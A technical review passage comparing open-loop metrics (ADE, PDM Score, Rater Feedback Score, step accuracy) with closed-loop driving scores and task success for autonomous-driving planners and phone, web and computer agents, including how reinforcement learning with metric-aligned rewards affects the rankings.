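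The results in *DriveE2E* are similar. AD-MLP had an average error of 8.36 metres and succeeded on 1% of routes, so ranking by distance correctly placed it last. But VAD had a smaller error than UniAD (0.89 metres against 1.08), even though UniAD drove better. On these harder benchmarks, distance could be used to identify a very poor planner, but it was unreliable for choosing between competent ones.

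### Seven planners on Bench2Drive

A comparison of seven end-to-end planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also shows no clear relation between distance and driving score. The ranks here run from the smallest to the largest value in each column:

| Planner | Distance (m) | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 1 | 37.72 | 2 | 1 |
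| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 2 | 52.80 | 6 | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 3 | 39.42 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 4 | 65.89 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 5 | 39.88 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 6 | 42.91 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 7 | 23.63 | 1 | 36 |

If smaller distances reliably went with better driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. The paper prints −0.36, but its own table gives a weaker value. The squared differences add up to 64, so

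$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times (7^2 - 1)} = -0.14$$

Even this weak relation depends on TCP, which ranks last on both measures. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so the planners further from the expert tended to drive better.

Seven planners are too few to establish whether distance from the human's path is related to driving score. The correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. The same planner's driving score can also vary by about five points between runs, while UniAD, VAD and ThinkTwice are within about two points of one another.

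TCP's position also depends on its version and on how the benchmark penalises slow driving. *MAPLE* (2026) lists a version of TCP with the same distance of 1.70 metres and a driving score of 59.9. UniAD scores 45.8 in that table, although its plans deviate from the expert's by less than half as much.

Distance from the human's path predicts simulated driving better when researchers compare versions of the same planner. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites a finding from the robotaxi company Waymo that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures both fall as one family of models gets more data and computing power. The relation does not hold across different designs, just as match rate in Go tracked playing strength only among networks trained in the same way.

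Even for a single planner, a smaller distance can accompany worse driving. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examines the effect of continued training on new data. Over 12 runs with PlanTF, changes in ADE and in closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.77, with the sign set so that a positive value means agreement. But the final planner had a lower ADE than the original in six runs, and it did worse on every closed-loop measure in all 12. A developer who used ADE to decide which updates to release would therefore have approved six planners that drove worse than the original. In one case, the error over eight seconds fell by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score dropped from 0.53 to 0.45.

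By late 2026, *LaWanle* (2026) had called the disagreement between distance-based and simulated tests well documented, and newer benchmarks such as NAVSIM had replaced distance with simulated results. But researchers still report ADE. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for open-loop tests and includes distance from the human path in closed-loop tests only as a diagnostic.

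The results partly support ADE. The two models with the smallest open-loop errors in ordinary driving also had the fewest at-fault collisions in simulation, but LCDrive had the third-smallest error and the most at-fault collisions.

### Collisions close to the human's path

In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (September 2026), Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues tested VaVAM, an imitative planner, in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings. They reported that VaVAM's paths were closer to the human's in episodes with a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in those it completed (2.0 metres).

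Speed could explain the reported difference. Suppose a planner always drives 20% slower than the human. Over three seconds, its average distance from the human's position is 3 metres if the human drives at 10 metres per second, but only 1.8 metres at 6 metres per second. If collisions happened mostly in crowded scenes where the human drove about 40% more slowly, the planner would show the same difference without being any more human-like there. Zhang and colleagues do not break the distances down by speed.

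Episode length could also affect the distances, because a car that completes a route has more time to fall behind the human's recorded position than one that crashes early. VaVAM's plans vary at random, so researchers could run the same scene many times and compare the runs that crash with those that don't. They could also divide each distance by how far the human travelled in the same period. Without such a check, the medians show that a small distance does not guarantee safety, but they don't show that driving like a human makes collisions more likely.

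Zhang and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem by comparing each plan with a smoothed version that has the same starting position and end point. Smoothing changed VaVAM's average distance from the human path by only 3 centimetres, but its closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. UniAD's smoothed plans were 3 centimetres further from the human path, and its score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

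ADE misses the difference because it measures each position separately. In a plan with six positions half a second apart, moving one forward by half a metre adds at most 0.08 metres to ADE. But it changes the acceleration required at that point by 4 metres per second squared, nearly as much as hard braking. Smoothing reduced the share of positions in VaVAM's plans that required movements beyond the limits Zhang and colleagues used from 44% to zero.

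Much of VaVAM's gain in HUGSIM came from a smoother ride. Across the full test set, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. But smoothing also helped in AlpaSim, a simulator that does not score comfort. VaVAM's overall score there rose from 11.0 to 24.5, and its at-fault collision rate fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, although it left the road slightly more often.

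## Driving policies trained by reinforcement, and the scores that replaced distance

The nuPlan comparison showed that distance from the human's path can undervalue good driving, but it included no planner trained by reinforcement. Two newer scores make such planners easier to evaluate. The PDM Score grades a simulation of the planned path over a few seconds. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares the path with others that people have rated. Researchers also use both scores as rewards, so a planner trained by reinforcement can now have the same advantage on them that an imitator has on distance.

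### The PDM Score

*NAVSIM* (2024) is a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings. A planner receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score, combines five results, each between 0 and 1:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5 \cdot EP + 5 \cdot TTC + 2 \cdot C}{12}$$

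NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. If either NC or DAC is 0, the whole score is 0. TTC, time to collision, is 0 if the car ever comes so close to another road user that holding its speed and direction would soon cause a crash. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits. EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparison, covers in the same scene.

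A safe and comfortable plan with 80% of PDM-Closed's progress gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. The formula does not use the human's path, so a plan can score higher than the human. The recorded drivers score 94.8 out of 100 and lose nearly all of their points on progress, where they score 87.5.

Many paths through the same scene can do well on this score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) searched 103,288 NAVSIM scenes for alternatives to the recorded path and collected 256 high-scoring candidates per scene in all but 25 of them. Many of the 256 must be nearly identical, so they don't represent 256 different manoeuvres, but a distance score would rate only the recorded path as perfect.

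The PDM Score also separates planners that distance could not. On nuScenes, a network given only the car's own motion came as close to the human's path as full planners did. On NAVSIM, a similar network scores 65.6, while four planners with cameras score between 83.4 and 84.0. Much of this separation comes from the choice of scenes, because *NAVSIM* leaves out those where holding speed and direction already scores above 80. Before that filter, this rule scored 79 and human drivers scored 91. After it, the rule scored about 21. On ordinary recordings, then, it would also be easy to get a good PDM Score without observing the road.

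### Eight planners on two benchmarks

A four-second simulation in which nobody reacts to the car is still far from real driving. To see how well it predicts longer drives, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator:

| Planner | PDM Score | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
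|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDM Score and driving score is 0.90. In the same paper's data, the correlation between distance and driving score is close to zero, but it was measured mostly on other planners. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt are in both sets. PDM Score ranks these three in the same order as driving score, while distance reverses the order, since UniAD stays closest to the expert and drives worst. With only three planners, either result could easily be chance.

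The sample is also very small. With eight planners, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weakest planners, which are low on both scores. The correlation is only 0.60 among the five planners with the highest PDM Scores, which a developer would most want to tell apart.

SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It ranks third on PDM Score but fifth on driving score, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. SafeDrive has the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it makes less progress than SparseDriveV2, and CARLA can penalise slow cars.

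That explanation does not fit the paper's own data well. SafeDrive makes more progress than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both drove better. The driving scores in this comparison also follow a protocol that, according to the same paper, reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive beats both on every part of the PDM Score that varies between planners, so changing the weights could not put it behind them. The cause may be something that four seconds of replayed traffic cannot test, such as how other drivers react. Noise may also contribute, because driving scores vary by about five points between runs and SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by seven.

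### Starting beside the recorded path

NAVSIM's first version, like other open-loop benchmarks, starts every test from a state that the human driver reached, so a planner's score doesn't drop if it recovers poorly from small errors. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage that tests recovery, and the result became NAVSIM v2.

They first reconstructed each recorded scene in three dimensions so they could render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions. They then prepared new starting points around the place the human had reached after four seconds. These were spaced half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side, and 5 metres apart along the road. The planner made one plan from the original recording and one from each new point, about 12 per scene.

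The second-stage score is a weighted average of the scores s_i from the new points. A point x_i counts for more if it lies close to x̂, the place where the planner's first path ended:

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = s_1 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With σ² set to 0.1, a point 0.1 metres from the end of the path gets about twice the weight of one 0.4 metres away. The planner is therefore tested mainly from states it would have reached. This takes less computation than full simulation because all the images exist before the test begins. An eight-second nuPlan simulation also calls the planner 80 times, compared with about 13 times here.

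Both stages use an extended PDM Score. It adds driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights to the gates, and it adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average.

Cao and colleagues compared the method's scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost zero for ADE. These figures probably make the PDM Score look better than it is, because *NAVSIM* describes it as a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, and two nearly identical formulas should favor the same planners. The comparison with Bench2Drive is much smaller but more independent.

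The second stage reveals a weakness in imitative planners. One of them, LTF, scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering barely lowered its score. From the new starting points, it scored 44.2. Those tests begin four seconds later, so some may be harder, but Cao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to starting away from the human's path.

NAVSIM v2 still depends on the recorded human driver in two ways. First, the starting points for the second test are placed around the human's position rather than the planner's. If a planner moves into the next lane, about 3.5 metres over, its second test starts at least 1.5 metres from where the planner would have been. Second, the extended score doesn't penalise a fault if the human committed the same one in that scene. This is sensible where everyone has to cross a line to get past a parked lorry.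 But if the human chose to wait, a planner that crosses the line loses points even if passing was just as safe. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the rule may leave real mistakes unpenalised because human driving is not always safe.

By March 2026, PDM-Closed led the public ranking with 56.6, ahead of the learned planner DrivoR with 54.5. PDM-Closed had an advantage because it receives perfect information about its surroundings and also sets the standard for progress, so it scores 100 on that measure.

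### The Rater Feedback Score

Some situations are hard to grade by rule. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, give the example of a flock of birds on the road, for which a simulator has no reliable positions or future movements. They also point out that briefly leaving the road can be the right way to avoid a crash, even though doing so would receive a PDM Score of 0. Their dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of such rare events from Waymo's driving logs.

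Plans are scored using human ratings of alternative paths. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the critical moment, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three and mark each out of 10. They deduct two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three must be a good path, with a mark of 6 or more.

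The Rater Feedback Score compares a plan with these three paths at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. For a path with mark s, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(d-1,\;0)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Δ is the gap between the plan and the rated path, measured along the road and sideways, and τ is the tolerance in each direction. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres along and 1.8 metres sideways after 5 seconds. At very low speeds, these tolerances are halved. The plan is scored against all three rated paths at each of the two times, and its highest score at each time counts. The final score is the average of those two scores, with a minimum of 4.

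If a path has a mark of 10, a plan that is 1.2 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds scores 6.3 for that moment. If the plan is within the tolerance after 5 seconds, it scores 10 for that moment, and its final score is 8.2. The score falls quickly outside the tolerance. A plan that exceeds the tolerance by 40% at both moments scores 4, and at high speed this means a sideways gap of only 1.4 metres after 3 seconds and 2.5 metres after 5.

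This is still an expert-similarity score, but with three references instead of one. A good plan that isn't close to any of the rated paths gets a 4. In one example from Xu, Lin and colleagues, all three rated paths turn left, and a plan that turns right also gets a 4. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 gets a 4 as well.

The three reference paths may also not all be good. Raters deliberately include paths that show different and possibly worse behaviour, and many of the third-ranked paths have marks below 6. In a scene with one good path and two bad ones, the score works much like distance to a single expert, but with a tolerance. Xu, Lin and colleagues could measure the effect by asking raters to mark a sample of the plans that received a score of 4. If many of those plans were good, three references would be too few.

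### Planners that rank differently on distance and ratings

Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's benchmark, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild relation between ADE and the rater score. A table in Tang, You and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, shows how the two can disagree for one system:

| Planner | Rater score | 3-second ADE (m) | 5-second ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES | 7.39 | 1.59 | 3.31 |
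| Dream-VLA | 7.17 | 2.87 | 4.15 |
| AutoVLA | 6.94 | 1.62 | 3.59 |
| LightEMMA | 6.52 | 1.71 | 3.74 |
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 1.87 | 4.11 |

Four of the five planners in the table are in the same order on every measure. The exception is Dream-VLA, which has the second-best rater score but would rank last on distance alone. Its entry is labelled GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to the same situation and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely.

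A bias against reinforcement learning would produce this pattern, but the table is not enough to establish one. Tang and colleagues do not give Dream-VLA's reward. AutoVLA may also have been trained with reinforcement learning, since Xu, Lin and colleagues describe a version that used GRPO with ADE as its reward. They report a rater score of 7.56 for it, well above the 6.94 here, so the two papers probably refer to different versions. HERMES, trained to minimise squared distance from the recorded path, is best on all three measures.

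The two scores can also disagree for planners trained without reinforcement learning. HMVLM, one such planner, had a worse ADE than many other submissions but one of the best rater scores. The scores can also improve together. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changed how a planner compresses its camera images and kept the rest of the training the same. The rater score rose from 7.71 to 8.00, and the 5-second ADE fell by 10%. A planner with a better representation of the scene should do better on any reasonable score, so a comparison of training methods has to hold such differences constant.

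### One model before and after preference tuning

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, come closer to such a comparison because they trained a single model in several ways. It had already learned to imitate recorded traffic. For each scene, they generated 12 paths from it and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that reads images and text, to pick the best. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to make the chosen path more likely and the other 11 less likely. If w is the chosen path and l one of the others, the loss for that pair is

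$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original and σ is the logistic function. β controls how far the model may move from that copy, much like the penalty in other reinforcement methods. DPO involves no trial and error, so it is related to reinforcement learning but not a full example of it. But its training signal is a judgement of which path is better, and the model does not have to copy a recording.

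| Training | Rater score | 5-second ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Preference tuning alone | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Further imitation alone | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and preference tuning | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Preference tuning alone made the model's ADE 22% worse and its rater score slightly better, so someone who looked only at ADE would have rejected it. The model and the starting weights were the same, so differences in design can't explain the result. However, the small gain in rater score comes from a validation set of 479 scenes, and Xu, Jerfel and colleagues give no margin of error.

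Further imitation improved the rater score much more. In that version, the model learned from the path that raters had marked highest. This gave it an advantage on both scores, because ADE measured distance to that same path, and the model earned the top rater mark in a scene whenever it came close enough to the path.

Adding preference tuning to imitation improved both scores again, so moving away from pure imitation does not have to increase distance from the expert. In the chess and Go experiments, moderate search similarly made a clone both stronger and more human-like. A policy is most likely to score worse on distance when nothing else in training keeps it near the expert's path.

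### Training on the test score

Reinforcement learning can also align a policy with a metric, by using that metric as the reward. Xu, Lin and colleagues compare AutoVLA with Poutine, another planner submitted to their benchmark and also trained with GRPO. AutoVLA's reward was ADE, while Poutine's was the Rater Feedback Score itself. Reinforcement training improved both planners, but Poutine improved more and reached 7.99, against 7.56 for AutoVLA. The two also learned from different datasets and used different written reasoning, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

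Xu, Lin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test. Knowing that a planner was trained with RL is not enough to predict which score will favour it, as was also true of the phone and web programs that earned reward for matching recorded actions.

The PDM Score suits this kind of training because a computer can calculate it for any path in a recorded scene. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result. Hydra-MDP, which won the first NAVSIM contest in 2024, also trained on the score, but without reinforcement learning. It extended TransFuser, an imitative planner, by learning to predict the parts of the PDM Score for many sample paths, then picked a path using those predictions and a score for similarity to the human. Its PDM Score was 91.3, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, whose results varied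 by only about 0.4 between training runs.

Some of Hydra-MDP's 7.4-point lead over TransFuser probably reflects better driving. In the earlier comparison of seven planners on Bench2Drive, which scores driving with a different formula from the PDM Score, Hydra-MDP drove much better than UniAD even though its plans were further from the expert's. But Hydra-MDP and UniAD differ in more than their training signal, so this result does not show how much of the lead over TransFuser would carry over to Bench2Drive.

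A planner trained on the PDM Score can also exploit the way the score trades safety for progress. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the best version of DrivoR scores 94.6, almost the same as the human's 94.8. Its progress score is higher than the human's (91.6 against 87.5), but it scores 99.1 on collisions and 99.2 on staying on the road, while the human scores 100 on both. The extra progress adds 4.1 × 5/12, or 1.7 points, which is enough to offset scores of zero in nearly two scenes out of every hundred.

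The comparison is somewhat unfair to DrivoR, because *NAVSIM* removed scenes in which the human's path scored below 80. The standard for progress is also questionable. *NAVSIM* treats PDM-Closed's progress as an approximate safe maximum, but PDM-Closed has a collision score of only 94.6 in the same table, so the progress that other planners are rewarded for matching sometimes comes from a drive that ended in a collision.

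### Drivers that learn from self-play

Self-play trains a driving policy without human recordings. Many copies of the policy drive in the same simulated traffic, and each collects reward for its own trip. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them. The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), which trained one policy to control cars, pedestrians and cyclists, according to *SHRED* (2026).

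This training does not push the policy towards human paths, so a distance score would probably rank it below an equally skilled imitator. But some of its difference from human driving would be a real fault. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. DORA had the same problem in Diplomacy, where the conventions it learned by playing copies of itself failed with other players.

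The remedies are similar too. *SPACeR* adds a reward for behaviour that is likely under a model of human traffic, and an earlier method, HR-PPO, adds an imitation loss. *TerraZero* objects that such a loss ties the policy to recorded behaviour and stops the policy from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* also avoids anchoring its policy to human behaviour. Which side is right depends on how much of human driving is convention that others rely on and how much is habit. Distance from a recorded path cannot distinguish between the two.

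*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to planners that use camera images. It combines self-play with DAgger, which collects the right action for states the learner itself has reached. The paper reports that driving improved steadily with more simulated experience and that the skill carried over to real camera data.

Other attempts show how much the learned driving depends on the reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they were meant to be used. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through the test junctions without collisions. But they ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to make way. They did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks.

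The PDM Score does not check whether a car obeys stop signs. Its first version also ignores traffic lights, which the extended version adds. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction can therefore get full marks. Measuring distance from the human driver's recorded path would reveal the error, because the human stopped. After 3 seconds at 8 metres per second, the car could be up to 24 metres from the human's position.

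## Phone, web and computer agents: repeating the recorded click against finishing the task

An agent that operates a phone or computer receives an instruction, such as "buy a textbook", and a screenshot. It responds with an action, gets the next screenshot, and continues until it declares the task finished. Developers often train these agents on recordings of people, first by imitation and then by RL with a reward for repeating the recorded action. Both stages train the agent to match the recordings, so a match score may favour it over an agent that learned in some other way.

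### Scoring steps and scoring tasks

AndroidControl is a collection of recorded phone tasks, and Mind2Web has recordings from more than 100 websites. In both, the agent sees the instruction, a recorded screenshot and the actions taken so far. Its answer counts as correct only if the type of action, any text it enters and the position on the screen all match the recording. *Step accuracy* is the share of correct answers.

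In AndroidControl, each step has two instructions. The high-level one states the goal of the whole task, and the low-level one describes the next step, such as "click the confirm button".

Papers differ in how they check a click's position. Some accept any click within a fixed distance of the recorded point, even though buttons vary greatly in size. In the GUI-Libra experiments, Yang and colleagues instead find the screen element nearest to the predicted click and check whether it is the recorded one.

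Other benchmarks carry out the agent's actions and measure the share of tasks it finishes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Setting | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 20 apps on emulated phones | Rules that check the phone's final state |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 | 154 | Websites on a local server | Automatic checks, partly by a language model |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live websites | A language model that reviews the actions and screenshots |

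*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 agents and recommended task success as the standard measure for comparing them. But the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. On Online-Mind2Web, the smallest GUI-Libra agent had a success rate of 13.7% with one language model as judge and 29.0% with another. AndroidWorld avoids this problem because it uses rules to check the phone itself.

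### Two ways to reopen a tab

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, a project on desktop agents, watched an agent reopen a closed browser tab in two ways. In some runs it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, and in others it went through the history menu. Suppose that the recorded person used the menu, in four steps. One agent relies on the shortcut, while another follows the menu but clicks the wrong tab:

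| Recorded step | Agent with the shortcut | Agent with the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Open the browser menu | No match | Match |
| Choose "History" | No match | Match |
| Click the closed tab | No match | No match |
| Declare the task finished | Match | Match |
| **Step accuracy** | **25%** | **75%** |
| **Task finished when carried out** | **Yes** | **No** |

The shortcut would have finished the task immediately, but the test keeps showing the agent screens from a route it would not have taken. The other agent's mistake has no consequences in the test because the last screenshot shows the correct tab open.

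Agents often reach the goal without repeating the whole recording. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored seven trained agents on 2,689 phone tasks in two ways. An agent succeeded if it reached the last page of the recording, and it fully matched if every action agreed with the recorded one. Their own agent, which can detect an error and go back, succeeded on 54.1% of tasks but fully matched on only 33.5%. At least 38% of its successes therefore included an action that differed from the recording. Some of these actions may have been detours or wrong choices, since success required only reaching the last page.

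Even so, the two scores ranked the seven agents in the same order, apart from one tie on full matches. Every agent's full-match rate was 15 to 21 percentage points below its success rate, so full matches understated all seven by a similar amount. ReachAgent was scored before and after an RL stage, which raised its success from 45.3% to 46.5% and its full matches from 27.5% to 29.8%. The match score did not undervalue RL here, but the agents had probably all learned from the same recordings. The gap between the two scores might vary more among agents trained differently.

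### Equal on steps, unequal on tasks

Yang and colleagues compared agents with very different training. Each of their GUI-Libra agents is a single model with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on recorded steps by imitation and then by RL. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, general OpenAI models, each paired with UGround, a separate model that locates a described element on the screen.

| System | Step accuracy on AndroidControl | Tasks finished on AndroidWorld |
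|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 48.7% |

With high-level instructions, GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o matched the recorded steps about equally often. But GPT-4o finished 49 of the 115 tasks that Yang and colleagues could run, compared with 29 for GUI-Libra-3B, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

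The reversal between GUI-Libra-8B and GPT-5 is much weaker evidence, because either of the two differences behind it could be chance. The step test has 398 steps, so a lead of 3 percentage points is a difference of 12 steps. On AndroidWorld, GPT-5 finished only seven more tasks.

The test was this small partly because Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's labels are wrong. They started with 500 steps and used a model to remove those whose recorded action disagreed with its written description. Without this filter, an agent that always acted correctly could have scored only about 80%.

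GUI-Libra's training data included recordings from AndroidControl, so its agents could learn the habits of the people who made those recordings. GPT-4o may have lost points by choosing valid actions that differed from the recorded ones. But the systems also differ in size, design and most of their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

The results with low-level instructions suggest another explanation. These instructions leave few valid alternatives, and with them GUI-Libra-3B matched 85.9% of steps and GPT-4o 78.4%. Given only the goal, both matched about 57%. GUI-Libra-3B was therefore better at carrying out a described step, while GPT-4o's match rate fell less when it had to decide what to do next. Such decisions may matter more over a whole task, because an agent can often repeat a click that missed. Blind human review of GPT-4o's mismatched actions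 would show how many were valid.

Yang and colleagues report step accuracy and task success for 17 systems, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.79. Much of that agreement comes from weak systems that do badly on both. Among the ten systems with the highest step accuracy, the correlation is only 0.52.

Six of the 17 systems have step accuracies between 56.5% and 59.3%. Of these, the two GUI-Libra agents finished the fewest tasks, 25.2% and 29.6%, while the other four finished between 32.2% and 42.6%. This would be expected if training on the recordings raised step accuracy more than ability, but the other four systems use larger models, which may also explain why they finished more tasks. Either way, step accuracy did not put the agents with GUI-Libra's RL training at a disadvantage and, if anything, overstated their ability.

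### Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching

In the RL stage of GUI-Libra, the agent proposes eight actions for each recorded screen. Nine tenths of the reward depends on whether the action matches the recording, and the rest on whether the answer has the right format. The agent learns from these rewards with GRPO, the algorithm also used to train some of the driving planners. It never carries out its actions during this stage, so it cannot learn from their consequences.

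The surgical RL policies also had a reward for matching and fell behind imitation. Here, RL improved both step accuracy and task success. Yang and colleagues trained several versions of the same 3B model:

| Training | Step accuracy on AndroidControl | Tasks finished on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary imitation | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Action-focused imitation | 44.5% | 13.0% |
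| Action-focused imitation, then RL without a penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Action-focused imitation, then RL with a penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% |

Action-focused imitation gives more weight to the words that specify the action and its position, and it mixes in examples without written reasoning. It finished 15 tasks, compared with 6 for ordinary imitation, even though its step accuracy was slightly lower. Step accuracy can thus fail to reflect an improvement even between two imitation learners. But the versions with RL had both higher step accuracy and higher task success than either imitation learner.

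In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on recorded tasks from Chinese phone apps, using either imitation or RL with a reward for matching the recordings. They varied the number of tasks from 16 to more than 8,000. Here too, RL matched the recordings more often than imitation did with the same amount of data. Its lead was modest on apps seen in training and much larger on unseen apps.

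Metric alignment helps RL in this comparison, but it would not by itself explain why the lead was largest on unfamiliar apps. That pattern suggests the RL agents also learned something more general. But the comparison measured matches with recorded actions, so it does not show whether the agents finished more tasks.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The penalty in the table limits how far RL can move the agent from the model it started with. Without it, the training reward kept rising while step accuracy on the test set and success on AndroidWorld got worse. The agent's choices also became less varied, which suggests it was overfitting to the recorded actions.

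A moderate penalty worked best. The 3B agent finished 25.2% of AndroidWorld tasks with a penalty weight of 0.001, 21.7% with 0.01 and 20.0% with 0.05. The last two results are four and six tasks below the first.

Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty also makes step accuracy a better guide to task success. It keeps the agent closer to familiar screens and limits how much probability it can shift between the recorded action and other valid ones, the two quantities in their offline-to-online bound. They tested this with intermediate versions saved while they trained the 3B and 7B agents:

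| RL training | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The reported significance levels imply about 14 saved versions in each row. With so few, the difference between the rows could plausibly be due to chance. Versions from the same training run also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent agents would.

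A separate experiment on pointing fits the explanation. Yang and colleagues trained agents to click on an element described in the instruction, a task with one step and one correct target. Performance rose and then levelled off, without the decline seen in the multi-step setting. Scores on two pointing benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.98 without the penalty, even higher than with it. But pointing differs from a whole task in both the number of steps and the number of valid actions, so the experiment doesn't show which difference makes the penalty useful.

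### Softer updates for mismatched actions

Since a mismatched action may still be valid, Yang and colleagues also reduced how strongly RL discourages it. They multiply the negative updates for a screen by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,p,\; 1)$$

where p is the share of the eight proposed actions that match the recording, and λ₀ and κ are constants. If few actions match, the agent may prefer another valid route, so the updates should be gentler. If most match, the remaining actions are more likely to be mistakes.

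For the 4B agent, λ₀ was 0.5 and κ was 1.5. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of the eight actions matches, and we ignore the small reward for format, the match scores 2.65 and each mismatch scores −0.38. The multiplier is then 0.69, which softens each negative score to −0.26. With three or more matches, the multiplier is 1 and the scores stay the same.

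The method raised the 4B agent's success on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, a gain of four tasks. Its success on WebArena-Lite-v2 rose from 22.2% to 24.4%.

The settings for two other agents provide little support for the idea because they nearly disable the method. For the 3B agent, λ₀ was 0.9 and κ was 0.5, so the formula changes the updates only when exactly one action matches, and by less than 4%. For the 7B agent, κ was negative, so the formula softens updates only when seven of the eight actions match, again by less than 4%.

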